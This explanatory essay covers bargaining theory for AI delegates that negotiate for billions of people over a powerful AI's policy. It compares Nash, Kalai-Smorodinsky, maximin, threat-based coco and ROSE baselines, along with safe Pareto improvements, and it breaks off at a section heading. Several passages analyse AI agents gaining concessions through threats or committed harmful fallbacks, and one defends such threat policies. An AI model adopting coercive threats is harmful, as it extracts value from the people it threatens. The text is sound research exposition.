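# Choosing the Negotiation Baseline When AI Delegates Bargain for Billions of People

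## What a negotiation baseline is and how it decides who gets what

A negotiation baseline is the list of payoffs, one per person, that a bargain assumes will result if the parties reach no agreement. Economists usually call it the disagreement point. Books on negotiation use a closely related concept, the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If two people haggle over a used car and fail to agree, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money. The baseline is much less obvious when everyone alive is bargaining over what a very powerful AI will do.

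Suppose every person has a delegate, an AI that negotiates for them and represents their wishes perfectly. The delegates must agree on one plan for a single powerful AI, and the plan will affect all their clients. Because the clients want different things, the delegates need a rule for choosing the plan. The two best-known rules in bargaining theory both use each person's gain over a baseline. Changing the baseline can therefore change the plan, even if the rule, the people and their wishes stay the same.

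One scheme of this kind grew out of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Arbital's wiki entry on the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, borrows a parliamentary model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The model is meant to let a small group with strong feelings about one question, such as vegans about the treatment of animals, spend its influence on that question without having to seize the AI. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, calls the result Parliamentarian CEV, or PCEV. In PCEV, delegates of billions of humans negotiate and vote as if a lottery would settle the vote. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wanted a formal definition of the best outcome for a whole society, which an AI with many users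 could aim at. She proposed a baseline that leaves out one person at a time.

Whether such a bargain works also matters in practice. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If agreeing on a shared AI is too difficult or unattractive, they will build separate ones and race each other.

Limited AI delegates already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed participants about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and how they liked to haggle. Custom agents then traded on Slack, and the owners met to swap the goods. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with AI help, and AI-written proposals created more joint surplus than manual ones. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public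 platform on which 159 agents had joined 140 deliberations for their users, though the platform picks a winning statement by ranking and so needs no baseline. Real agents fall well short of perfect representation, but assuming it is still useful because any problems that remain can't be blamed on the delegates.

### Utilities, feasible outcomes and the two rules

The model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). It starts with a utility function for each person, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Gambles get numbers too, and a fair coin toss between two outcomes must score halfway between them.

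The feasible set contains every list of payoffs, one per person, that some agreement would produce. With a shared AI, an agreement is a policy for the AI to follow. It can also be a lottery between policies; in Critch's version, the machine draws a random number at the start to choose which policy to follow. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is feasible.

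The baseline is one more list of payoffs, d₁ to dₙ. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any single party can bring about the baseline by saying no, while every other outcome requires everyone's consent.

Nash bargaining looks at the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

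(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here xᵢ is what person i gets. Because the formula multiplies people's gains over their baselines, an outcome that leaves anyone close to their baseline tends to score badly. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the outcome is Pareto optimal; people in symmetrical positions get equal payoffs; rescaling someone's utility numbers does not change which outcome is chosen; and neither does removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway.

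That last condition has always been the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms and got a different rule. They replaced the disputed condition with a demand about growth: if new options appear that favour one person and leave everyone else's best hope unchanged, that person should not end up worse off. Their rule needs one extra number for each person, aᵢ, the most that person could get at any feasible outcome that keeps everybody at or above the baseline. It then gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, as high a fraction as the feasible set allows:

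(xᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ) is equal for all i

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rules often give the same result, but Kıbrıs has an example where they can differ. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. Both get zero utility if the talks fail. When each side's utility is linear in the tariff (1 − t for the Union, t for the candidate), both rules give a tariff of one half. If the candidate is instead risk-averse, with a utility of √t, the tariff falls to about 0.33 under the Nash rule and 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so risk aversion hurts the candidate less under the second rule.

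### Why the baseline has to come from somewhere else

A utility function has no built-in zero that marks where a person is doing neither well nor badly. Nash notes that if u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Temperature is similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and you can't determine from a thermometer reading which zero is right. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, uses this freedom to set everyone's zero at the no-agreement outcome, as Nash had done.

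Without subtracting the baseline, the split would depend on how each person's utility happens to be numbered. Suppose Ada and Ben divide 100 units of something, and each person's utility equals the number of units they receive. The product of their utilities is largest when each gets 50 units. If we add 40 to every number in Ada's utility function, her preferences stay the same, but the product is now largest when she gets 30 units and Ben gets 70, so she loses 20 units because of an arbitrary change in numbering. Using gains over a baseline avoids this, because the added 40 appears in both her payoff and her baseline and cancels out.

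The utilitarian rule needs no baseline because it chooses the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. Its choice doesn't depend on where each party's zero is set, but it does depend on the units of utility, which are also arbitrary. Doubling all of Ada's numbers doubles her weight in the sum without changing her preferences. Kıbrıs observes that the rule can also leave a party with less than they would have had with no deal.

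Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, replaces the given disagreement outcome with a reference point determined together with the solution, by maximising the Nash product over both. So a baseline need not always be an outside input. But the product grows as the reference payoffs fall, which suggests that the reference would come from outcomes that are bad for the people involved. This is alarming if the feasible set includes everything a very powerful AI could do to people.

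### Dividing 100 units

If Ada and Ben both get nothing when they fail to agree, Ada gains x from a deal and Ben gains 100 − x. The product x(100 − x) is largest at x = 50, so they split the units evenly.

Now suppose Ada would have 40 units without a deal and Ben would still have nothing. The product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x). An even split gives 10 × 50 = 500, and a 60–40 split in Ada's favor gives 20 × 40 = 800. The maximum is 30 × 30 = 900, when Ada gets 70 and Ben gets 30. This is the same as giving each of them their baseline and splitting the remaining 60 equally. Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining gives the same answer, since each could have gained at most 60 and each gets half of that.

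| Baseline (Ada, Ben) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40, 0 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| 40, 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 0, −40 | 70, 30 | 58.3, 41.7 |

In the bottom row, Ada has nothing to fall back on, but Ben would lose 40 units if the talks failed. Under Nash bargaining, this helps Ada exactly as much as a 40-unit fallback of her own would. Her share is smaller under Kalai-Smorodinsky because she can gain at most the 100 units on the table, whereas Ben, who starts from a loss, could gain as much as 140. She still gets more than an even split. Under both rules, then, one side can benefit from making the other's fallback worse.

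### From two people to eight billion

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, each of whom gets an equal part of the surplus. If T is the total to divide, D is the sum of all the baselines, and everybody's utility is linear in units, then person i receives

xᵢ = dᵢ + (T − D)/n

Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining agrees here as well, provided the baselines are zero or more, because everyone's largest possible gain is the same T − D.

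Suppose the pot is still 100 units and Ada's baseline is still 40, but eight billion people now share in the bargain, and everyone except Ada has a baseline of zero. Ada gets her 40 units plus an equal share of the remaining 60, which is less than a hundred-millionth of a unit. Everyone else gets only that share. With two people, splitting the surplus gave Ben 30 units to Ada's 70, but with billions it gives each person almost nothing, so what a person gets depends almost entirely on their baseline.

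A fixed pot is a harsh assumption. If the pot grows to 100 units per person, Ada gets 140 and everyone else gets almost exactly 100. Her advantage reduces each of their shares by five billionths of a unit, which nobody would notice. The effect is much larger when the baseline favours a large group. If half of humanity has a baseline of 90 and the other half has zero, the first half ends up with 145 each and the second with 55. The gap of 90 remains whatever the size of the population, because everyone gets the same share of the surplus.

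By the same formula, if a powerful AI makes the pot enormous, say a million units per person, a head start of 90 hardly matters to anyone whose utility is linear. Baselines that differ only in ordinary wealth might then be fairly harmless. A large pot helps much less when the baseline gives one person the entire world, or has everyone else gang up on a single victim, because those differences can be as large as anything the AI could produce.

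### What would happen, and what a designer should stipulate

The term BATNA conflates what would happen if the talks failed with what the designer of a procedure should set as the fallback.

In Nash's example, the two questions have the same answer. Bill and Jack barter items such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife, and if they don't agree, each goes home with his own things. Nash explicitly assumed that neither man could affect the other's well-being without consent. Likewise, a participant in *Project Deal* who turned down every offer kept the item. In both cases, property law fixed the baseline before bargaining began. No such law determines who owns the future conduct of a powerful AI, and people who fail to agree about it can do each other great harm.

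The factual question is harder than it looks, even in business. In *BATNAs in Negotiation*, Sebenius (2017) notes that people often misread "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA) as excluding negotiation, although the best alternative to a deal with one party is often a deal with another. With billions of delegates, "no agreement" could therefore mean a patchwork of agreements among coalitions. People also treat a BATNA as independent of the other side. Sebenius objects that spouses, or a union and the shippers it works for, will probably still be dealing with each other after a refusal, so their no-deal options are linked. Everyone on a planet with a powerful AI is in the same position, since nobody can walk away.

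A BATNA can shape a deal even if no one falls back on it, as Ada's 40 units shaped the split. Treating it as a last resort that matters only at an impasse is another of the errors. Sebenius also objects to the complaint of having "no BATNA", because something always follows a refusal, even if it is jail. It is useful to ask of any deal, "as compared to what?"

Bargaining theorists have found that the right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient; in the other, because the talks might break down. Both models lead to the Nash solution in the limit, but with different disagreement points. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*,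 complain that economists often "naively" use outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would really take it, and the prediction did well in their experiment. If Ada's 40 units are an offer from a third party, and bargaining with Ben would bring her 50 anyway, she will not leave, and the split stays at 50 and 50. If she instead receives the 40 units while the talks continue, the better prediction is 70 for Ada and 30 for Ben.

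Where a refusal would lead to a fight, the factual baseline is the expected result of the fight. József Sákovics and a co-author build a theory of bargaining among many parties in which the settlement follows from how the conflict after a disagreement would turn out. This is plausible as a description of politics but much less attractive as advice to somebody designing an AI for all of humanity, because it entitles stronger parties to more.

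Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways of reading a bargaining rule. Nash meant his rule to describe what rational bargainers will do, but it can also be read as a prescription of the kind an arbitrator would recommend. An arbitrator can stipulate a baseline that nobody expects to occur. PCEV does this openly, having its delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, though no lottery takes place.

A designer who stipulates a baseline still needs powerful parties to accept it. Before the shared AI exists, a government or company that could build its own will compare the bargain with going it alone, and it may not join if the stipulated baseline leaves it with less. Most of the eight billion people have no such option. If the baseline ignores what each party could do alone, the project risks losing parties whose cooperation it needs. But basing it closely on those alternatives rewards the same parties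 for being able to defect. It is hard to see how any baseline could avoid both problems completely.

The bargaining rule will not correct a bad choice of baseline. Two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same baseline get the same solution, however different they are in other respects. Kıbrıs reports this as a standing criticism of the approach. If Ada's baseline is 40, she gets 70, whether she earned the 40 units or would have stolen them. Any moral distinction between earning and stealing has to go into the baseline or into the list of preferences that count.

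### Four tests for a baseline

The standard model assumes that some feasible outcome is better than the baseline for every party. If the baseline is 60 units for Ada and 60 for Ben, no division of 100 units is better for both. The assumption is much more fragile with large numbers of people, because one person who cannot gain is enough to break it. That person's factor in the Nash product is zero for every outcome the rule allows, so the product is always zero and all those outcomes tie. Someone with a hostile preference, a sincere wish that other people fare badly, could be in this position whenever the baseline is bad enough for everybody else.

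A baseline can allow large improvements for everyone and still divide power in an ugly way. In the case of 145 and 55 units, everyone does better than their baseline, but the half that started from zero might still ask why it started there.

A baseline may also reward people for being dangerous. In the bottom row of the table, Ben's exposure to a loss is worth up to 20 units to Ada, so she has a motive to create it. Sebenius, writing for business negotiators, lists worsening the other side's alternative among the moves to consider. Threats of this sort are a tactic, and people would presumably stop making them if they gained nothing. Hostile preferences are harder to discourage because they are sincere, and a perfect delegate will press them as faithfully as any other wish.

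Somebody also has to be able to compute the baseline, which consists of eight billion people's payoffs in a world that will probably never exist. An error in one person's baseline changes what that person receives by almost the same amount. Predicting the outcome of a global conflict is much harder than dividing a stock of resources by the number of people alive. If only the AI can do the calculation, the delegates will have to trust it for the most important number in the negotiation.

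## What others could do to you: guaranteed minimums and threats

### The maximin baseline

One candidate for the baseline is the most each person could guarantee themselves even if everyone else tried to hurt them, which game theorists call the maximin payoff. It is a serious candidate because someone who can be sure of getting 40 units on their own has no reason to sign a deal that gives them 30.

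This baseline is harmless when two people haggle over a car, because the law stops either of them from doing anything much worse to the other than walking away. Kosoy objects to what it means for a whole society. Alice's maximin payoff comes from a world where everyone else is trying to make her life as bad as possible, which Kosoy considers an unhealthy and unnatural place to start. Bob's comes from a different world, where everyone else, including Alice, is trying to do the same to him. The baseline therefore combines payoffs from billions of hypothetical worlds, and usually no single world could produce them all.

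A commenter on Kosoy's proposal defended the maximin baseline. It is so low that almost any plan is a Pareto improvement, which makes deals easy to find. People who have seen a proof that their rational baseline is low may also accept a wider range of offers. And the bargain can't leave anyone worse off than they could have guaranteed themselves, which protects the unluckiest participant.

Kosoy replied that a person can hardly survive alone, so not existing is usually about as good as the maximin payoff and can be far better. A promise never to push someone below the worst that the rest of humanity could do to them therefore protects them very little. The point about framing applies to human negotiators, and perfect delegates wouldn't need the encouragement. But the commenter is right that deals are easy to find. With a maximin baseline, the delegates will rarely fail to agree, even if some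 of their clients have hostile preferences.

### What very deep floors do to the bargain

Deep floors also change how Nash bargaining behaves. Let zero stand for an ordinary life, and suppose that person i's floor lies a depth Dᵢ below it. Nash bargaining then picks the outcome with the largest product of the terms (xᵢ + Dᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which outcome wins, and each term of the sum becomes

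log(Dᵢ + xᵢ) = log Dᵢ + log(1 + xᵢ/Dᵢ)

The first part is the same for every outcome, so it can't affect the choice. If Dᵢ is large compared with anything on offer, the second part is very close to xᵢ/Dᵢ. Nash bargaining therefore comes close to maximising

x₁/D₁ + x₂/D₂ + … + xₙ/Dₙ

This is a sum of utilities in which each person's weight is one divided by the depth of their floor, so the people whom others can hurt most get the least weight.

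Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 units, and Alice's floor is −1,000 while Bob's is −2,000. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of their gains above these floors, (x + 1,000)(2,100 − x), where x is Alice's share. The product grows until x reaches 550, so Alice gets all 100 units. Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining gives a less extreme split, with 65.6 units for Alice and 34.4 for Bob.

Equal floors cause trouble too. If both floors are −1,000, a plan that gives Alice and Bob 50 units each scores 1,050 × 1,050 = 1,102,500. A plan that gives one of them nothing and the other 103 wins with 1,000 × 1,103 = 1,103,000. With a baseline of zero, the unequal plan would have scored zero. It wins here because even someone who gets nothing is far above a catastrophic baseline.

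People with hostile preferences also do well. Take 1,000 ordinary people for whom a good life is worth 1 and the worst that others could inflict is −100, and add one person who cares only about making the others' total as low as possible. The hostile person's floor is the world in which all 1,000 live well, because that is the worst outcome the others could impose on them. The hostile person gains nothing in that world, so the Nash product is zero and the bargain has to make the 1,000 worse off. The product is largest when each of the 1,000 gives up about a tenth of a unit. Together they lose about 101 units, which is the difference between the best and the worst life for one person.

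With ten such haters, each ordinary person loses a full unit and ends up at zero. If the worst possible fate were −1,000 instead of −100, one hater would be enough. A powerful AI would presumably lower the floors a lot, since it could be used against people as well as for them.

### Threats chosen for their effect on the deal

The maximin baseline assumes that people will hurt each other, whether or not they would choose to. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations where threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the procedure in two stages. First, each side declares a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The sides then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gain over that point. Both can foresee the second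 stage, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the final split.

Suppose a deal between Alice and Bob is worth 100 units. Without a deal, Alice can stay passive, which leaves both at 0, or do harm, which leaves her at −10 and Bob at −60. Bob cannot threaten Alice. If Alice stays passive, they split the 100 evenly. If she commits to doing harm unless they agree, the gain from agreeing is 100 + 70 = 170 units, and each gets half of that, or 85. Alice ends up with −10 + 85 = 75 and Bob with −60 + 85 = 25. The threat gets Alice 25 units more than the even split, although carrying it out would leave her 10 units worse off than staying passive.

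| What the baseline assumes | Baseline (Alice, Bob) | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice stays passive | 0, 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Alice carries out her threat | −10, −60 | 75 | 25 |
| Maximin payoffs | 0, −60 | 80 | 20 |

Alice's capacity for harm helps her more under the maximin baseline than in the threat game. Bob's floor is −60 because Alice could harm him, while her own floor is 0 because she could stay passive. She can't do both, but the maximin baseline combines the two floors, so it includes the harm she could do to Bob but not what she would lose by doing it.

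The two baselines can also give different splits when the maximin payoffs are equal. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example where each of two players can guarantee exactly 0 and the best available total is 3, so each would get 1.5 under the maximin baseline. But one player has a move that leaves them one unit ahead whatever the other does, so Nash's threat solution gives 2 to that player and 1 to the other.

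Strength can matter even more than this. In an example from Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, two siblings are fighting over an inheritance of ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven euros and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. Nash bargaining would split the seven saved euros equally, giving them 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that once the siblings have granted each other the two and the one, they face the same fight over the remaining seven, and then over whatever is left after that. If they split the money two to one in every round, the stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros.

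### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach Nash's threat solution in a different way. They split any two-person game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If the players' payoffs are A and B, each receives (A + B)/2 in the cooperative part, so their interests coincide. In the competitive part, the first receives (A − B)/2 and the second (B − A)/2, so whatever one gains the other loses. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the player's payoff when both play hard in the competitive part.

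For Alice and Bob, the best total is 100, so the cooperative part is worth 50 to each. In the competitive part, Alice tries to finish as far ahead of Bob as she can. If she does harm, she gets −10 and Bob gets −60, which puts her 50 ahead. Half of that lead is added to her share and subtracted from Bob's, so she gets 50 + 25 = 75 and he gets 50 − 25 = 25, the same as in Nash's threat game.

The coco value looks much less harsh when nobody has a useful threat. In Kalai and Kalai's "sacrifice game", one player can do nothing, which leaves both at $0, or give up $1 so that the other gains $3. Under the coco value, the first player makes the sacrifice, the other pays them $2, and both end up $1 ahead.

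All this assumes that people can transfer payoffs to each other like money. Kalai and Kalai show that, under this assumption, the threat-based solutions of several theorists, including Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, coincide for two players with complete information. This is a strong assumption for a bargain over the future of the world, where some of what is at stake has no price.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to any number of people. For every possible group, they work out how far ahead the group could finish if it fought everyone else as a single team. A person's payoff depends on the average of these figures over the groups that include them, with each group size given the same total weight.

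In one example, each of a large number of people would receive 1 unit, but only if a regulator approves. The regulator's position is worth about a quarter of the total output, which for eight billion people is about two billion units for one person. Two regulators get 42% between them if both must approve, but 8.5% if either can approve alone. If the penalty for blocking everyone is a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the regulator's position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so a penalty of half the lost output reduces that value by three quarters.

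Kohlberg and Neyman want to measure how tempting corruption is, and they suggest using the measure to design better rules. They do not recommend that regulators collect the bribes. A designer who adopted the coco value as the fallback for a shared AI would be giving a bribe in advance to anyone able to block the project.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to this kind of reward on principle. He argued that a conception of justice has to settle conflicting claims without reference to people's capacity to intimidate and coerce, which rules out dividing things according to "threat advantage". He had in mind a case by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which a pianist and a trumpeter live on either side of a thin wall and have to divide up the evenings for playing. The trumpeter would rather both play at once than neither, while the pianist would rather neither play. Braithwaite's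 solution gives the trumpeter 26 evenings and the pianist 17, only because noise bothers the trumpeter less.

### Fallbacks that people would really choose

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor makes the more practical objection that the coco value encourages everyone to invent ever nastier ways of hurting each other. If you acquire an option that doesn't matter to you but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it, so a threat can be profitable even if nobody carries it out.

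Only the coco value meets every condition on a certain list, so any other solution has to drop at least one. Diffractor drops the condition that more options never hurt you. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent gets out of the way. If that driver becomes able to swerve, the opponent will start demanding that they do.

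Diffractor's alternative is to require that the fallback be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Alice's harm fails this test because, if the talks really collapsed, she would prefer 0 to −10 and stay passive. The fallback is therefore (0, 0), and the split returns to 50–50. Diffractor argues that a threat that works only because the other side gives in should not be taken seriously as a disagreement point.

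Correlated equilibria may be a better choice. They let people coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, and they are much easier to compute. But most games have many, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. The problem gets harder with more people, because what a group could achieve alone depends on whether everyone outside it is cooperating, fighting or acting separately. Diffractor presents the idea as a partial answer to an open question.

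Another weakness of equilibrium fallbacks, which Diffractor takes up in a later post, is that small changes in preferences can have large effects. Suppose Alice would lose only 0.01 units by harming Bob. She would still rather stay passive, and each gets 50. Now suppose she would enjoy harming him enough to gain 0.01 units. Harm becomes her sincere choice, the fallback becomes (0.01, −60), and her share jumps to about 80. This kind of fallback therefore removes the reward for bluffing but still greatly rewards agents who enjoy harming others. A comment on Diffractor's proposal makes the related point that agents would have an incentive to change their own preferences before the bargaining starts.

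The same discussion includes a defence of threats based on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance and doesn't reconsider it later. Alice's policy is to do harm if there is no deal. Bob foresees this and gives in, so she gains 75 units and never has to carry out the threat. A driver in Chicken can likewise adopt the policy of going straight whenever bargaining breaks down. On this view, Alice should judge the policy by what it actually brings her, even though she would regret the threat if she had to carry it out.

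This defence seems right, but it works for only one driver at a time. Diffractor notes that if two agents of this kind play Chicken, each convinced that it moved first, they crash. The defence also concerns what a clever bargainer would do, but a designer who can set the baseline doesn't have to reward a policy just because it would have worked.

Another suggestion from the comments is that the baseline should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down, so that people have a reason to prefer the deal. But nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent. The commenter assumes that some negotiations will fail and proposes learning from those. That might work for routine disputes between AI agents, but it's not much use for a bargain that humanity makes only once.

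### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". A random draw decides who moves first. The first mover commits to an action, assuming the other person will look after their own interests, and gives that person just enough to cooperate instead. The first mover keeps what this yields, and the other person gets the rest of the largest possible total. The ROSE value is the average over all possible move orders.

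For a fixed pot, this means averaging the best deal Alice could get without Bob walking away and the best deal Bob could get without Alice walking away. Without threats, these deals are (100, 0) and (0, 100), so each gets 50. Alice's threat of (−10, −60) changes nothing as long as no agreement can take units away from Bob, because 100 was already the most she could ask for. If Alice has 40 units of her own to fall back on, Bob's best deal is (40, 60), and the average gives her 70.

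Unlike Nash bargaining, the ROSE value gives Alice nothing extra if Bob stands to lose 40 units. In Diffractor's account, the disagreement point only limits how much each side can ask for. If failing to agree became much worse for you, the deal would stay the same unless your old fallback had been limiting what the other side could ask for.

The ROSE value also avoids the sudden jump. If Alice would gain 0.01 units from harming Bob, she gets 50.005 instead of 80. But people still benefit from having hostile preferences, and stronger ones benefit them more. Someone who would enjoy the harm as much as 40 units gets 70, the same as someone who owns 40 units.

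One commenter asked how an honest baker could make a living under this rule. Once the bread is baked, the baker can only hand it over or throw it away, and gains nothing from either. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays a cent. The coco value would split the bread's worth to the customer equally between the two, because it counts the baker's power to withhold the bread. The commenter suggests settling the price before baking, when the ingredients still cost something. The example suggests that a rule that ignores the power to hurt will also tend to ignore the power to withhold help, which people who supply valuable things often depend on.

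Diffractor proved that everyone's ROSE value is at least their maximin payoff, and that it stays the same if people acquire buttons that only destroy each other's utility. But Alice can raise her share with a conditional threat, by making every reply painful for Bob except the one that favours her. Her share rises only in proportion to what she gains, not to how much she could hurt him. If both sides perfect such threats, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets everything. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the delegates might have to bargain again over which one to use.

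### Commitments that can fail

Nash's threat game and the coco value both assume that the parties reach a deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, drops that assumption. Its model has two AI agents and two phases. In the first phase, each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. This phase ends when each agent knows the single "program", or bargaining procedure, that the other has committed to. In the second phase, the agents report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback.

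A program can depend on the other side's program. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's will eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. She might also close her channel so that Bob gains nothing by making a large demand before she is ready.

The model guarantees no particular outcome. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that nobody has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. It does not assume that the agents can read each other's source code, commit simultaneously or reach an equilibrium. Without an equilibrium, we have no reason to expect their demands to be compatible. If Alice commits to demanding 75 units and Bob commits to demanding 50, Alice gets −10 and Bob gets −60.

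Conditional commitments do not necessarily solve this, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60% before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but an opponent who knows about the promise has a reason to demand more.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Suppose two countries would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This would avoid the deaths a war would cause without either country giving up bargaining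 power.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Bob could build his delegate to treat some harmless event, such as the deletion of a worthless file, as exactly as bad as the 60-unit loss. Alice can then threaten to delete the file and win the same concessions. If the talks fail, she deletes the file and Bob is unharmed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to build this behaviour into agents based on language models, and stresses that Alice has to find the surrogate goal credible. If she ignores it and threatens Bob directly, the surrogate goal doesn't help him. If the surrogate goal works, she still gets her 75 units. Safe Pareto improvements make failed negotiations less destructive, but they don't change the advantage that Rawls objected to.

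Either party might refuse such a scheme for fear of looking soft, but DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found conditions under which each would agree. In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth 0 to each. The assistants fail to agree if each insists on its own client's favourite slot.

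The remedy is a program that first checks whether the original demands clash. If they do, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, depending on the other program, and they choose an efficient outcome that is in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to refuse a version of this that guarantees each of them their "Pareto meet minimum", the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example that is 1 each. For Alice and Bob it is 0 each, because the worst efficient division gives one of them nothing. So the guarantee rules out (−10, −60) but does not determine who gets the larger part of the 100.

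The intuition is that an offer to fall back to this point never gives your opponent more than they would have got by conceding everything, so it shouldn't tempt them to bargain harder. The proof needs more than the intuition, though:

- Each player can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to other programs.
- The players choose their programs independently of each other, and know everyone's payoffs.
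- Nobody expects the others to bargain harder against a program because it is willing to renegotiate.
- A player who is indifferent about offering more fallback outcomes will offer them.

The research agenda treats several of these as weak points. A party might base its demands on crude information, such as whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from opponents that do. DiGiovanni also reports that the 2024 algorithm makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the agenda leaves this to be formally checked. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a less transparent setting, in which others can verify a commitment only after the fact. Safe Pareto improvements can still exist there, but for some versions of the problem, determining whether one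 exists is computationally hard.

DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their proof to any number of players, but the guarantee may be much weaker in a bargain among billions. When two people divide a pot, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get nothing. But if even one person among the billions wants above all for Bob to suffer, the outcome in which Bob suffers as much as possible is efficient, because any relief for Bob would make that person worse off. Bob's guaranteed minimum is no better than that outcome, which may be hardly better than the maximin payoff that Kosoy rejected.

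## The world without the AI: extinction or the status quo

A designer can keep fights and threats out of the baseline by using a world in which nobody builds the shared AI. The forum debate includes two versions of this world. Kosoy once suggested a baseline in which everyone dies, arguing that this is a natural choice if the alternative to an aligned AI, one that does what its users want, is a misaligned AI that kills us all. A researcher who writes as davidad suggested a world in which life carries on without superintelligence. Each version uses a single world for everybody, whereas the maximin baseline combines billions of worlds.

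### Everyone dies

With extinction as the baseline, no agreement can give a person an outcome that they consider worse than death, which is a stronger guarantee than the maximin baseline provides. The extinction baseline is also comparatively easy to work out, because it requires estimating only how bad each person would find it if everyone died, not predicting a war. Kosoy thought an AI could estimate this by considering what would happen if it pursued some unaligned goal, but admitted that the approach was weird and risky.

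If the baseline is extinction, wealth and armies give no one a bargaining advantage, because everyone is dead in the world without the AI. A government that could build its own AI may dislike this. Kosoy wanted key stakeholders to accept the result rather than start an AI race or a war, and the extinction baseline alone doesn't ensure that they would.

People also differ in how much they would lose by dying. Suppose Ada values bare survival as much as 40 units of whatever the AI produces, while Ben doesn't value it at all, and they have 100 units to divide. Ada is in the same position as Ben when he stood to lose 40 units, so Nash bargaining gives her 30 units and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining gives her 41.7. If 8 billion people divide an average of 100 units per person, and half of them are like Ada and half like Ben, those like Ada get 80 units each and those like Ben get 120.

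Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) state the general principle in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party with little to gain from agreement has the stronger bargaining position. The extinction baseline therefore gives an odd advantage to people who don't much mind dying.

### A person whom millions hate

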